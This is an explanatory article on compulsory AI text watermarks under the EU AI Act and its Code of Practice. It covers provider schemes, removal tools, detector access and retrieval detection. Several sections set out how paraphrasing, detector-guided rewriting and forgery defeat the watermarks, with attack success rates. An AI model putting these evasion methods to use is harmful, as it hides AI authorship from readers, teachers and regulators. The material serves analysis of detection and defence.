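European law made text watermarks compulsory in August 2026, three years after researchers began removing them by paraphrasing. When OpenAI held back its own watermark, it said in a 2024 statement, quoted in BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool that can reveal whether text has been created by AI*, that bad actors could easily get around it by having another model reword the text. It also worried about stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language. In July 2026, the software engineer Sean Goedecke still knew of only one provider, Google, that said it watermarked text (*Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, 2026). Google had watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026).

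### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. According to the European Commission, this requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

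The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, sets out how companies can meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate, so signatories can demonstrate compliance by following it. Other companies must persuade national authorities, case by case, that their own methods are good enough.

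About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's (2026) list, updated on 18 November, has 266 signatories, of which 103 signed the section for AI providers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among them. The list does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Article 50(2) binds any company that offers such systems in the EU, whether or not it signed.

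Europe's rule matters more for text than some other marking rules do. California's AI Transparency Act, for example, requires large providers to mark images, video and audio but not text, according to the think tank CEPA.

### The Code's rules for plain text

The Code requires both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file, for most content, including text inside PDFs and Word documents. Plain text, such as an answer in a chat window, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. The Code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words). The Code's drafters expect this threshold to fall as methods improve.

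The Code's rules on robustness distinguish "typical processing" from malicious behaviour. Typical processing includes replacing words, paraphrasing, and translating a text into another language and back. Researchers usually study paraphrasing as an attack, but the Code also treats it as ordinary use, which watermarks should survive as far as technically feasible. Signatories must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate removal and forgery.

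Neither the reliability rule nor the robustness rule sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can rely on their own tests, which the authorities may review. An absolute requirement to survive paraphrasing would probably have ruled out all six watermarks in the MarkSec comparison, where a plain rewrite removed most of the marks. The phrase "technically feasible" avoids that result but does not specify how much of a watermark's signal must survive.

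Signatories to the Code must normally offer a free detector to anyone who may encounter the content. For plain text, they may restrict access to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. The stated reason for this exception is the risk of misleading or low-confidence results, and it applies only until more reliable detectors become standard.

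The Code also bars signatories from offering or promoting tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. The ban would cover a dedicated watermark remover, but probably not a general chatbot that paraphrases text on request. Signatories must prohibit users from removing metadata, but that clause does not mention watermarks.

Open models leave a larger gap because Article 50(2) applies to providers of AI systems, and the Code only encourages companies that supply a model by itself to build in a watermark. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer can use software that leaves the watermark out.

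### What the AI companies did

According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, Anthropic first disclosed its watermark by updating a help page, and users cannot turn the watermark off. In a fuller explanation on 14 August, Anthropic said it would use a version of Google's SynthID-Text. By December, Anthropic listed 19 Claude models with text watermarks, including several released before August. The watermark also appears when customers use these models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

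Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka questioned this, since the company could add the mark only for European users without retraining the model. Anthropic says it does not yet have a durable way to limit watermarking by region. A reader pointed out to Raschka that people in the EU may use text that Claude wrote for someone elsewhere.

Anthropic gives no detection rates in its two explanations. It says that light editing will probably leave some of the watermark in place, while replacing every word will remove it. Detection is still in private preview, open to the kinds of expert organisation named in the Code and to some businesses that must check marks on their own Claude output. In late November, Stellman (2026) noted in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test a text.

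OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. It endorsed the Code in June, and its *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) described how it marks images but described no watermark for text. On 5 October, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company planned to add it by default to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but only in the EU and over several weeks. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it on anywhere. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector, which OpenAI has not made public because of the risk of errors.

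Xiang Li, the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained textGrain in an interview with a Chinese science newspaper (Fan [樊], 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to describe the weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but any particular key favours one word. Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding tokens fully determine the choice. With textGrain, the choice remains partly random, and the designers limit how much of the model's freedom of choice, measured as entropy, the watermark may use up.

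In its own tests, OpenAI set the false positive rate at 1%. On psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. In a test on 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

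These losses are close to what the earlier dilution arithmetic predicts. If each piece of evidence depends on three consecutive tokens, random replacements should reduce detection from 92% to about 65% and 23%. If it depends on four, the figures are about 55% and 13%. By the same reasoning, a text with a quarter of its words replaced would have to be about 3,000 tokens long to restore 92% detection.

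Mistral published its own method in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December, the day the transition period ended. The method uses a rule mathematically equivalent to Aaronson's, but picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so the same prompt can produce different answers. For unedited 256-token texts, Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked ones at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's. It also reports that the method beat SynthID-Text, textGrain and the method in *TextSeal2* (2026) in a comparison Mistral ran itself.

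Google continues to watermark Gemini's text. Microsoft, Meta and Mistral have committed to marking by signing the Code, but a given product of theirs may not yet watermark its text. The clearest case of marked text from a Microsoft service is the output of Anthropic's Claude, which carries Anthropic's mark when customers use the model through Microsoft Foundry.

### The removal tools of August

Watermark removers appeared within days of Anthropic's first announcement. On 13 August, SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) described several new web tools and a project with more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Existing humanizers joined the market.

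Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, built the first version of the most popular remover in about five hours. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool had over 14,000 stars by 19 August. US searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week, and some subscribers had cancelled Claude. These figures indicate interest in removing the mark, but they don't measure whether people succeeded.

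Many of the tools only removed metadata or hidden characters. Removing metadata can strip the label from an image or document, but it does not affect a watermark in the choice of words. Anthropic says its text watermark uses no hidden characters, and OpenAI says the same of textGrain. The tools' developers may have been responding to Goedecke's suggestion in July that both companies sometimes swapped ordinary spaces or punctuation for lookalike characters, although he was unsure whether they did so as a watermark.

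Only rewriting affects the watermark itself. SC Media reported that Meyer and some other developers admitted their tools could not yet do this. Six days later, Stanciuc said that Meyer's tool removed metadata and hidden characters and then rewrote the text, but with no guarantee that the watermark was gone.

Almost none of the developers could prove that their tools worked, because they had no detector for Claude's watermark. In a convincing test, such a detector would find the mark in a text before the tool altered it and not afterwards. A low score from an ordinary AI text detector would not be enough, because those detectors do not check for the watermark.

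Some of the text that people put through these tools in August, perhaps most or even all of it, probably had no watermark to remove. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic began marking Claude's text on 2 August, but in its explanation of 14 August the company still promised watermarks in "future Claude models".

A tool that has a capable model rewrite the whole text may still work, since the plain rewrites in the MarkSec tests needed no feedback from a detector. But published tests since August have not settled how well the deployed watermarks resist such tools. Desyatirikov looked for signs that Claude carried a watermark but did not test whether paraphrasing removed it. Mistral compared the methods on models it could run itself, not on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's synonym test comes closest to what is needed, but the company ran it on its own watermark. The Code requires signatories to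 give independent researchers access to their detectors, so outsiders should now be able to run a proper test.

### Is a removable watermark worth having?

Goedecke argues that text watermarks will always be trivial to remove, because even a fairly weak unwatermarked model can paraphrase the text. He also predicted that a free public detector would let people keep changing a text until it was no longer flagged. That has not happened so far, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. The restriction also makes it harder for a falsely accused writer to check the text.

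His third objection is that interoperability would force companies to publish how their watermarks work. The Code requires less. By 2 February 2027, signatories must provide a way to find or reach the right detector, for example by routing a query to it or running a shared service. They can do this without sharing their keys.

Raschka agrees that rewording with another model removes the watermark, but thinks it could make the text worse because the remover has to change many words without knowing which ones matter. The MarkSec results, which rely on an automatic judge, suggest the damage is usually small in short passages.

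Anthropic replies that it is "arguable" whether a text is still AI-generated after a complete rewrite. This is reasonable if a person rewrote it. But if another model did, a model still chose all the words, and a reader who wants to know whether AI wrote the text has lost the evidence.

The better case for watermarks is that many people copy AI text without trying to disguise it. By OpenAI's figures for 400-token texts, finding the mark in an unedited text multiplies the odds that the text came from a watermarked OpenAI model by 92, and not finding it divides them by about 12. If synonyms have replaced a quarter of the words, those factors fall to 17 and 1.2. A watermark can therefore support a claim that a model was involved, but its absence is weak evidence against that claim when someone may have edited the text.

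Other critics object to marking people's own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that writes its own releases and uses Claude to tidy, translate or format them. Meyer told Business Insider he favours attribution but that this method "treats authorship as a binary thing".

This objection is weak for proofreading, which usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but stronger for translation, which carries the full watermark. Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied. But a company that watermarks everything its model writes also marks the text from these exempt uses.

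In IBM's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) rejects the fear that Claude's watermark will be a "scarlet letter" for anyone who uses AI, and suggests that the mark's strength might even indicate how much Claude contributed. Xiang Li, who is more cautious, told Fan that a watermark is a lead for further checking and cannot establish what share of a text AI wrote. Anthropic likewise says that its mark cannot distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. The title of the United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* makes the same distinction.

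These limits protect writers only if teachers, editors and employers respect them. Someone who openly uses Claude to translate their own essay has no reason to remove the watermark, and could face questions because of it.

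## What an adaptive defence would need

Email providers kept spam under control because they could update their filters quickly and check evidence that spammers could not change by rewording a message. Teachers, editors, platforms and AI companies have some of the same options for AI text. How much each option helps depends on whether the defence is a classifier, a watermark or a record of past output.

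### Fresh examples of evasion

Recipients can report spam that reaches their inboxes. But a teacher has no reason to report a paraphrased essay that evades the detector, and the student who knows it did will keep quiet. A developer who retrains only on flagged texts will therefore have no examples of the paraphrases that evaded detection.

Developers can make their own training examples by running AI text through paraphrasers and humanizers. But these examples are of limited use unless the detector also learns to recognise the output of tools the developers did not have.

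RADAR's developers trained it against their own paraphraser, yet it also held up well against the different one used in RAID. It then failed against a humanizer in 2026. Pangram's results are harder to interpret. It withstood StealthGPT, but its developers may have trained it on that tool's output. It failed against Undetectable AI, which may have been new to the detector or may have changed since the training.

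Training against known tools therefore seems to help against similar tools from the same period, but not reliably against later ones. A better test would be to train a detector on some humanizers and try it on others released later.

Attackers' training may carry over to new targets more easily than defenders' training does. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Abdulrahman Diaa and colleagues trained open paraphrasers to remove watermarks. They applied published watermarking methods with their own key, so they did not need access to any provider's detector. The paraphrasers also worked on watermarks they had not been trained against, with negligible loss of quality. This is probably because all these watermarks depend on the choice of tokens, so replacing tokens without changing the meaning works against all of them.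 A classifier, however, has to learn the traces that each rewriting tool leaves, and these can differ from tool to tool.

The European Commission's Code of Practice creates a limited reporting channel by requiring signatories to follow up substantiated shortcomings that third parties report. It also encourages them to join red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. A researcher's report can reveal a new kind of attack but, unlike email users' reports, does not supply thousands of labelled examples while evaders are still using that attack.

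### Retraining a classifier, replacing a watermark

A retrained classifier can test old texts again, so a university that keeps its students' essays can recheck them a year later. Email filtering lacks this advantage, because a better filter comes too late for someone who has already replied to a fraudster. If retraining explains why Undetectable AI fared so much worse later in 2026, the newer detectors might also catch many of the texts that passed earlier. The risk of later discovery may deter a student or researcher whose career would be at stake.

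Every new check also adds a risk of flagging innocent writers. If three successive versions of the classifier each flag 1% of human essays, up to 3% of honest students could be accused, or fewer if the versions tend to flag the same essays.

A watermark is fixed when the model writes the text. A provider that changes its key or method protects only what its models write from then on. The provider can improve how its detector weighs the evidence in older texts, but it cannot restore tokens that a paraphraser has replaced. A new key mainly helps against spoofing, because an attacker who has worked out the old pattern has to start again.

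Old watermark keys also have to remain usable, because someone may want to test a text years after a model wrote it. DKIM keys can be retired sooner, since a mail server normally checks the signature when the message arrives. The Code allows a signatory to retire a detector only if the replacement performs at least as well and can still read earlier marks. If a company stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for example because it is closing down, it must give the detector to the authorities.

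This rule preserves evidence about old texts but limits how a provider can respond to a compromised key. Anyone who has learned the old key's pattern can put it into new text, and the detector must still recognise it. Testers would need other evidence of the text's date to tell such a forgery from a genuine old text.

### What extra keys cost

Testing a text with more keys produces more false positives. If each of M keys has a false positive rate of α and their errors are independent, the share of human texts that match at least one key is

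1 − (1 − α)^M.

*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) proves that if the threshold stays the same, the false positive rate approaches 100% as the number of keys grows. In an experiment for *MarkTune* (2025), each of ten wrong keys triggered the detector on about 1% of watermarked texts, which matches the false positive rate set for unmarked text. The keys did not interfere with one another, but false positives still add up when a provider tests a text against all of them.

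The provider can compensate with a stricter threshold for each key, but this requires longer texts. The table shows the effect for a provider that introduces a new key every month and for one with 1,000 keys. The last column uses the green-list formula, in which the required length grows with the square of the threshold.

| Keys to test | Human texts flagged if each key's rate is 1% | Rate per key that keeps the total at 1% | Text length needed, relative to one key |
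|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 12 (one year) | 11% | 0.08% | 1.8 |
| 60 (five years) | 45% | 0.017% | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.001% | 3.4 |

Monthly rotation is therefore practical for long texts. A teacher who knows when students wrote an essay can also avoid most of the extra tests by checking only the keys in use at that time. Giving every user a separate key would be harder. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) tested systems with 20 to 2,000 keys and found that false detections increased with the number of keys.

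Each new key also needs its own check on human text. The false positive rates that designers calculate in advance are averages over all possible keys, and a particular key may favour common combinations of words. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a key for which unmarked text is 50.5% green instead of 50%. On a 200-token text, this raises the average z-score by only 0.14. On 10,000 tokens it raises it by 1, so a threshold of 4 flags about 130 human texts in 100,000 instead of 3. The paper's solution was to test 50 candidate keys on unmarked texts and choose the one that performed best.

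*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) reports a similar problem with a green-list watermark for models that do not write strictly from left to right. In a test of 600 unmarked responses with 100 keys, the threshold needed for a 1% false positive rate ranged from 1.75 to 2.98, depending on the key. Some of this spread may be chance, because 1% of 600 is only six responses.

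A provider can also use several keys at once, choosing one at random for each request. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025), Toluwani Aremu and colleagues use this against spoofing. A genuine text matches one key, whereas a forgery built from collected watermarked texts tends to match several. The method significantly reduced the success of known forgery attacks while keeping the overall false positive rate fixed. But a small pool of keys does not hide the watermark's existence. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) reports that outsiders could still detect green-list watermarks on three models that each used three keys.

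Mixing two keys within one text weakens the signal, because each token then carries evidence for only one of them. After plain rephrasing, Milis and colleagues' detector missed 70% of texts with a one-key version of Aaronson's watermark and 82% with a two-key version. For green lists, the miss rate rose from 90% to 95%. But the second key made forgery harder. When attackers could see the score of every token, it cut the success rate of green-list forgeries made by rephrasing from 79% to 39%.

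### Who may use the detector

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. This stops evaders from testing their rewrites, but it also stops most readers and accused writers from checking a text. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Byrne reports in *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (2026) that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

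DKIM avoids this conflict because the public key can verify a signature but cannot create one. Researchers have built text watermarks on the same principle, but according to Milis and colleagues, these either work only if an unbroken stretch of the original text survives or are impractical for text that leaves little choice of words.

Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They had the open model Qwen2.5-7B write watermarked answers, averaging 360 tokens, to 1,000 questions, and used a smaller model to rephrase them. To forge the watermark, they started with human answers. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a one-key watermark when the detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

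| Attack | No access to the detector | Yes/no answers | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing Aaronson's watermark by rephrasing | 70% | 81% | 99.9% |
| Removing a green-list watermark by rephrasing | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Removing Aaronson's watermark by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72% |
| Forging Aaronson's watermark by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56% |
| Forging a green-list watermark by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 79% |

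Publishing scores for individual tokens would be dangerous. An overall score reveals nearly as much, because an evader can change one word and see how the score changes. Yes/no answers help the evader much less, mainly by showing when to stop. The simulated evader used them by asking for increasingly free paraphrases and keeping the first one that passed. This changed the text slightly less than rephrasing without access to the detector.

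Rate limits would do little against that method. The evader raised the paraphraser's temperature in steps of 0.2, so reaching a temperature of 1 took at most five queries, fewer than a teacher would need to check one class's essays. Limits are more useful against someone who changes one word at a time and queries the detector after each change, which could take dozens of queries per text.

The Code encourages rate limits, but it requires free access with no limit on volume for regulators, journalists, researchers and educational institutions, among others. It also requires a detection service to delete submitted text immediately and keep at most minimal data, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. Deleting the text would make it harder to notice when someone submits slightly different versions of it, which Krishna and colleagues had suggested watching for in retrieval detection.

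Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the watermark. The model chooses each token with either a public or a private key, picked at random. Anyone can test for the public half, while the provider can test for both. An attacker guided by the public detector will tend to change the public signal more than the private one, so the provider calculates

T = S_public − S_private,

where each S is the total score under one key. In an untouched text, T should be close to zero. A large negative value suggests that someone has removed the public signal, and a large positive value suggests forgery. To judge how large a difference chance could produce, the provider randomly swaps the two scores at each token, recalculates T, and repeats this 50,000 times.

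The second test caught most forgeries when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew could stop before the imbalance became obvious. With access to token scores and permission to change up to 20% of the words, this attacker got nearly all forgeries past the public detector and 45% past the private checks as well. The second test also roughly doubles the false positive rate for unmarked text, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

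Ordinary paraphrasing, which needs no detector, evaded the private checks 81% of the time. Yes/no access to the detector did not make evading them much easier. These results weaken the case for keeping a yes/no detector secret, at least as protection against removal. The researchers, mostly at Meta, which has signed the Code, tested watermarks on small open models. Milis and colleagues did not test the deployed watermarks in Claude or ChatGPT, but they considered the rewriting step in Guillaume Meyer's watermark remover equivalent to their plain rephrasing.

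### Searching a record of past output

Retrieval detection compares a text with the outputs the provider has stored, and flags it if its similarity to any of them exceeds a threshold. It therefore does not need a pattern to survive paraphrasing.

Krishna and colleagues compared two ways of measuring similarity. One represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. The other, BM25, is a standard search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. In a test on GPT-3.5's answers to questions, with 3,000 stored texts, BM25 caught 96.2% of the heaviest paraphrases at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 85.1% for the meaning-based method and 38.1% for OpenAI's classifier.

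The better method, BM25, still relied on wording. A paraphraser can replace "however" or "important", but an essay on the French Revolution will probably keep "Robespierre" and "Jacobin". BM25 can use such distinctive words wherever they appear, while a watermark loses evidence whenever a paraphraser breaks up a short sequence of tokens. Retrieval is therefore more robust than the other methods.

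A larger record makes accidental matches more likely, so the threshold has to rise. As the number of stored passages grew from 1 million to 15 million, detection of paraphrases fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for passages based on books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for those based on Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues estimated that 5 million queries a day would produce almost 2 billion entries in a year. If detection kept falling by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase, it would be about 95% for books and 63% for Wikipedia at that size. This estimate extends far beyond the sizes tested, and better search methods might offset the loss. Testers could also restrict the search to a relevant period, such as the weeks when students were working on an assignment.

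Text length also affects retrieval, though less than it affects most watermarks. BM25 caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases when the text had only 20 tokens, but its detection rate began to level off at 50. Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT's output would need about 5 terabytes a month, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk.

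Sadasivan and colleagues later attacked retrieval with repeated paraphrasing, as they had attacked watermarks. Each rewrite can move the text further from the stored original, and several rounds made retrieval less reliable. Krishna and colleagues had objected that so many rewrites would change the meaning too much, but this objection is weaker when the attacker is a student who does not mind if the essay's points change.

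If an evader uses another company's hosted model for the last rewrite, and that company also stores its output, the finished paraphrase will match its record exactly. Someone who paraphrases with an open model on their own computer avoids this second record, and someone who also generates the first draft that way leaves no record.

The greatest obstacle is privacy. The provider must store everything its models write, including answers to medical questions, private letters and business plans. Even a yes/no detector can reveal something about these texts. An employer could submit a likely resignation letter to find out whether someone had asked the model to write one like it. Krishna and colleagues suggest admitting only trusted users, limiting queries and removing private details from the record. They also argue that detection could justify overriding a user's request to delete their data.

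The Code takes nearly the opposite position on deletion. It allows logging as an optional supplement but not as a sufficient measure on its own. Users must have control over what the provider logs and for how long, so an evader may be able to opt out. The provider must also delete the logs once they have served their purpose, after which retrieval cannot identify the text.

The Code also limits these logs to the model's output. Krishna and colleagues wanted to store prompts as well, because an evader can have the model write an essay in small pieces, adding each finished piece to the next prompt. Prompt and output together would contain the whole essay, but a provider that follows the Code would have only fragments in its logs, and would have to recognise the essay from those or find a way to join them.

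### Signatures and records of writing

Signed metadata is the closest technical equivalent to email authentication. The main standard, C2PA, records a file's origin and editing history. The Code's rule on signed metadata does not name a standard, but the news-industry standards body IPTC believes that only C2PA meets the rule's criteria.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all remove signed metadata. Copying a passage from a Word document into an email also loses the document's signature.

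This makes signatures unsuitable for catching people who want to hide their use of AI, but more useful to people who want to prove where a text came from. A newspaper could sign its articles so that readers can detect alterations, and announce that unsigned copies are unverified. A domain's owner can similarly use DMARC to ask servers to reject unauthenticated mail. The newspaper's signature would identify the publisher but not show whether a person or a model chose the words. Anthropic's file credentials are similarly limited, since they indicate only that Claude processed the file, not who wrote its content.

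The Code does provide one signature that can help with plain text. Anyone who uses a signatory's detector must be able to download a signed result that includes the time and a fingerprint of the text. An accused student could use it to check that the verdict applies to the essay they submitted, but not whether the verdict was right.

Drafts and revision histories can provide evidence of how someone wrote a text, and paraphrasing the final text does not create a convincing history. Word processors such as Google Docs already save earlier versions, so a teacher can see whether an essay developed over several days or was pasted in all at once, and can ask the student about the changes.

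A student could fake a revision history by retyping an AI essay over several evenings, or by having software imitate the typing and revisions. This may take more effort than running a paraphraser, but a model can also invent plausible drafts. Honest writers may have no history to show because they worked on paper, dictated the text or pasted it from another program, and requiring everyone to record every keystroke would be intrusive. A revision history is therefore more useful as evidence for an accused writer than as a test everyone must pass.

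### Which evaders have costs to raise?

Mass spam earned so little per message that the fraction of a cent it costs to reword each email could make it unprofitable. But a student can easily pay a thousand times as much to disguise an essay that counts towards a degree.

Spam also had to pass through the recipient's mail server, but an evader can paraphrase a text on their own computer, where no AI company can count, slow or block the attempts. The defender can act only once the evader submits or publishes the result.

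Platforms that receive text in bulk are in the strongest position to defend themselves. Someone who posts thousands of fake reviews, or fills websites with AI articles to earn advertising money, may make very little from each one. A marketplace can accept reviews only from verified buyers, a search engine can demote an entire website, and an advertising company can stop paying the site's owner. These measures make the operation less profitable without judging the wording, as blocking domains and payment accounts did for spam.

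A platform can also combine weak watermark evidence from many texts. By the earlier dilution arithmetic, one paraphrased 250-token post would provide little evidence, but five such posts would be enough if 30% of the token sequences survived, and 40 would be enough if 10% survived. The platform would need good evidence that the posts came from the same operator, and the posts would have to come from the same provider's watermarked models. The provider would also need to have checked its keys carefully, because small biases add up across many texts. Many product reviews may have no watermark, because the Code exempts texts under 200 tokens.

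An adaptive defence would need platforms to have access to the detectors. The Code encourages signatories to make detection available within distribution and communication platforms. Milis and colleagues suggest that providers could license the full, private detector to social media companies and plagiarism services while giving the public a weaker one. Platforms could then check text on arrival and compare the result with the account's history, much as mail providers do. Operators could respond by switching to unwatermarked models, but they would still need accounts, domains and ways to get paid.

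Commercial humanizers have payment accounts too, but the campaign against spam-advertised goods would be hard to repeat. Card networks acted after brand owners complained about sellers of counterfeit goods, whereas rewriting text is not in itself illegal. The Code's ban on circumvention tools covers only its signatories. Even if paid humanizers disappeared, evaders could still use free tools and open models.

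A teacher judging one essay can't combine evidence from many texts, but can ask the student to explain the argument or write part of it in class. Paraphrasing the essay doesn't help a student who doesn't understand it. These checks take time for every student, whereas an email provider can use one filter for millions of accounts. An editor considering an unknown author may be able to ask for drafts or an interview, but someone reading an anonymous article online usually can't.
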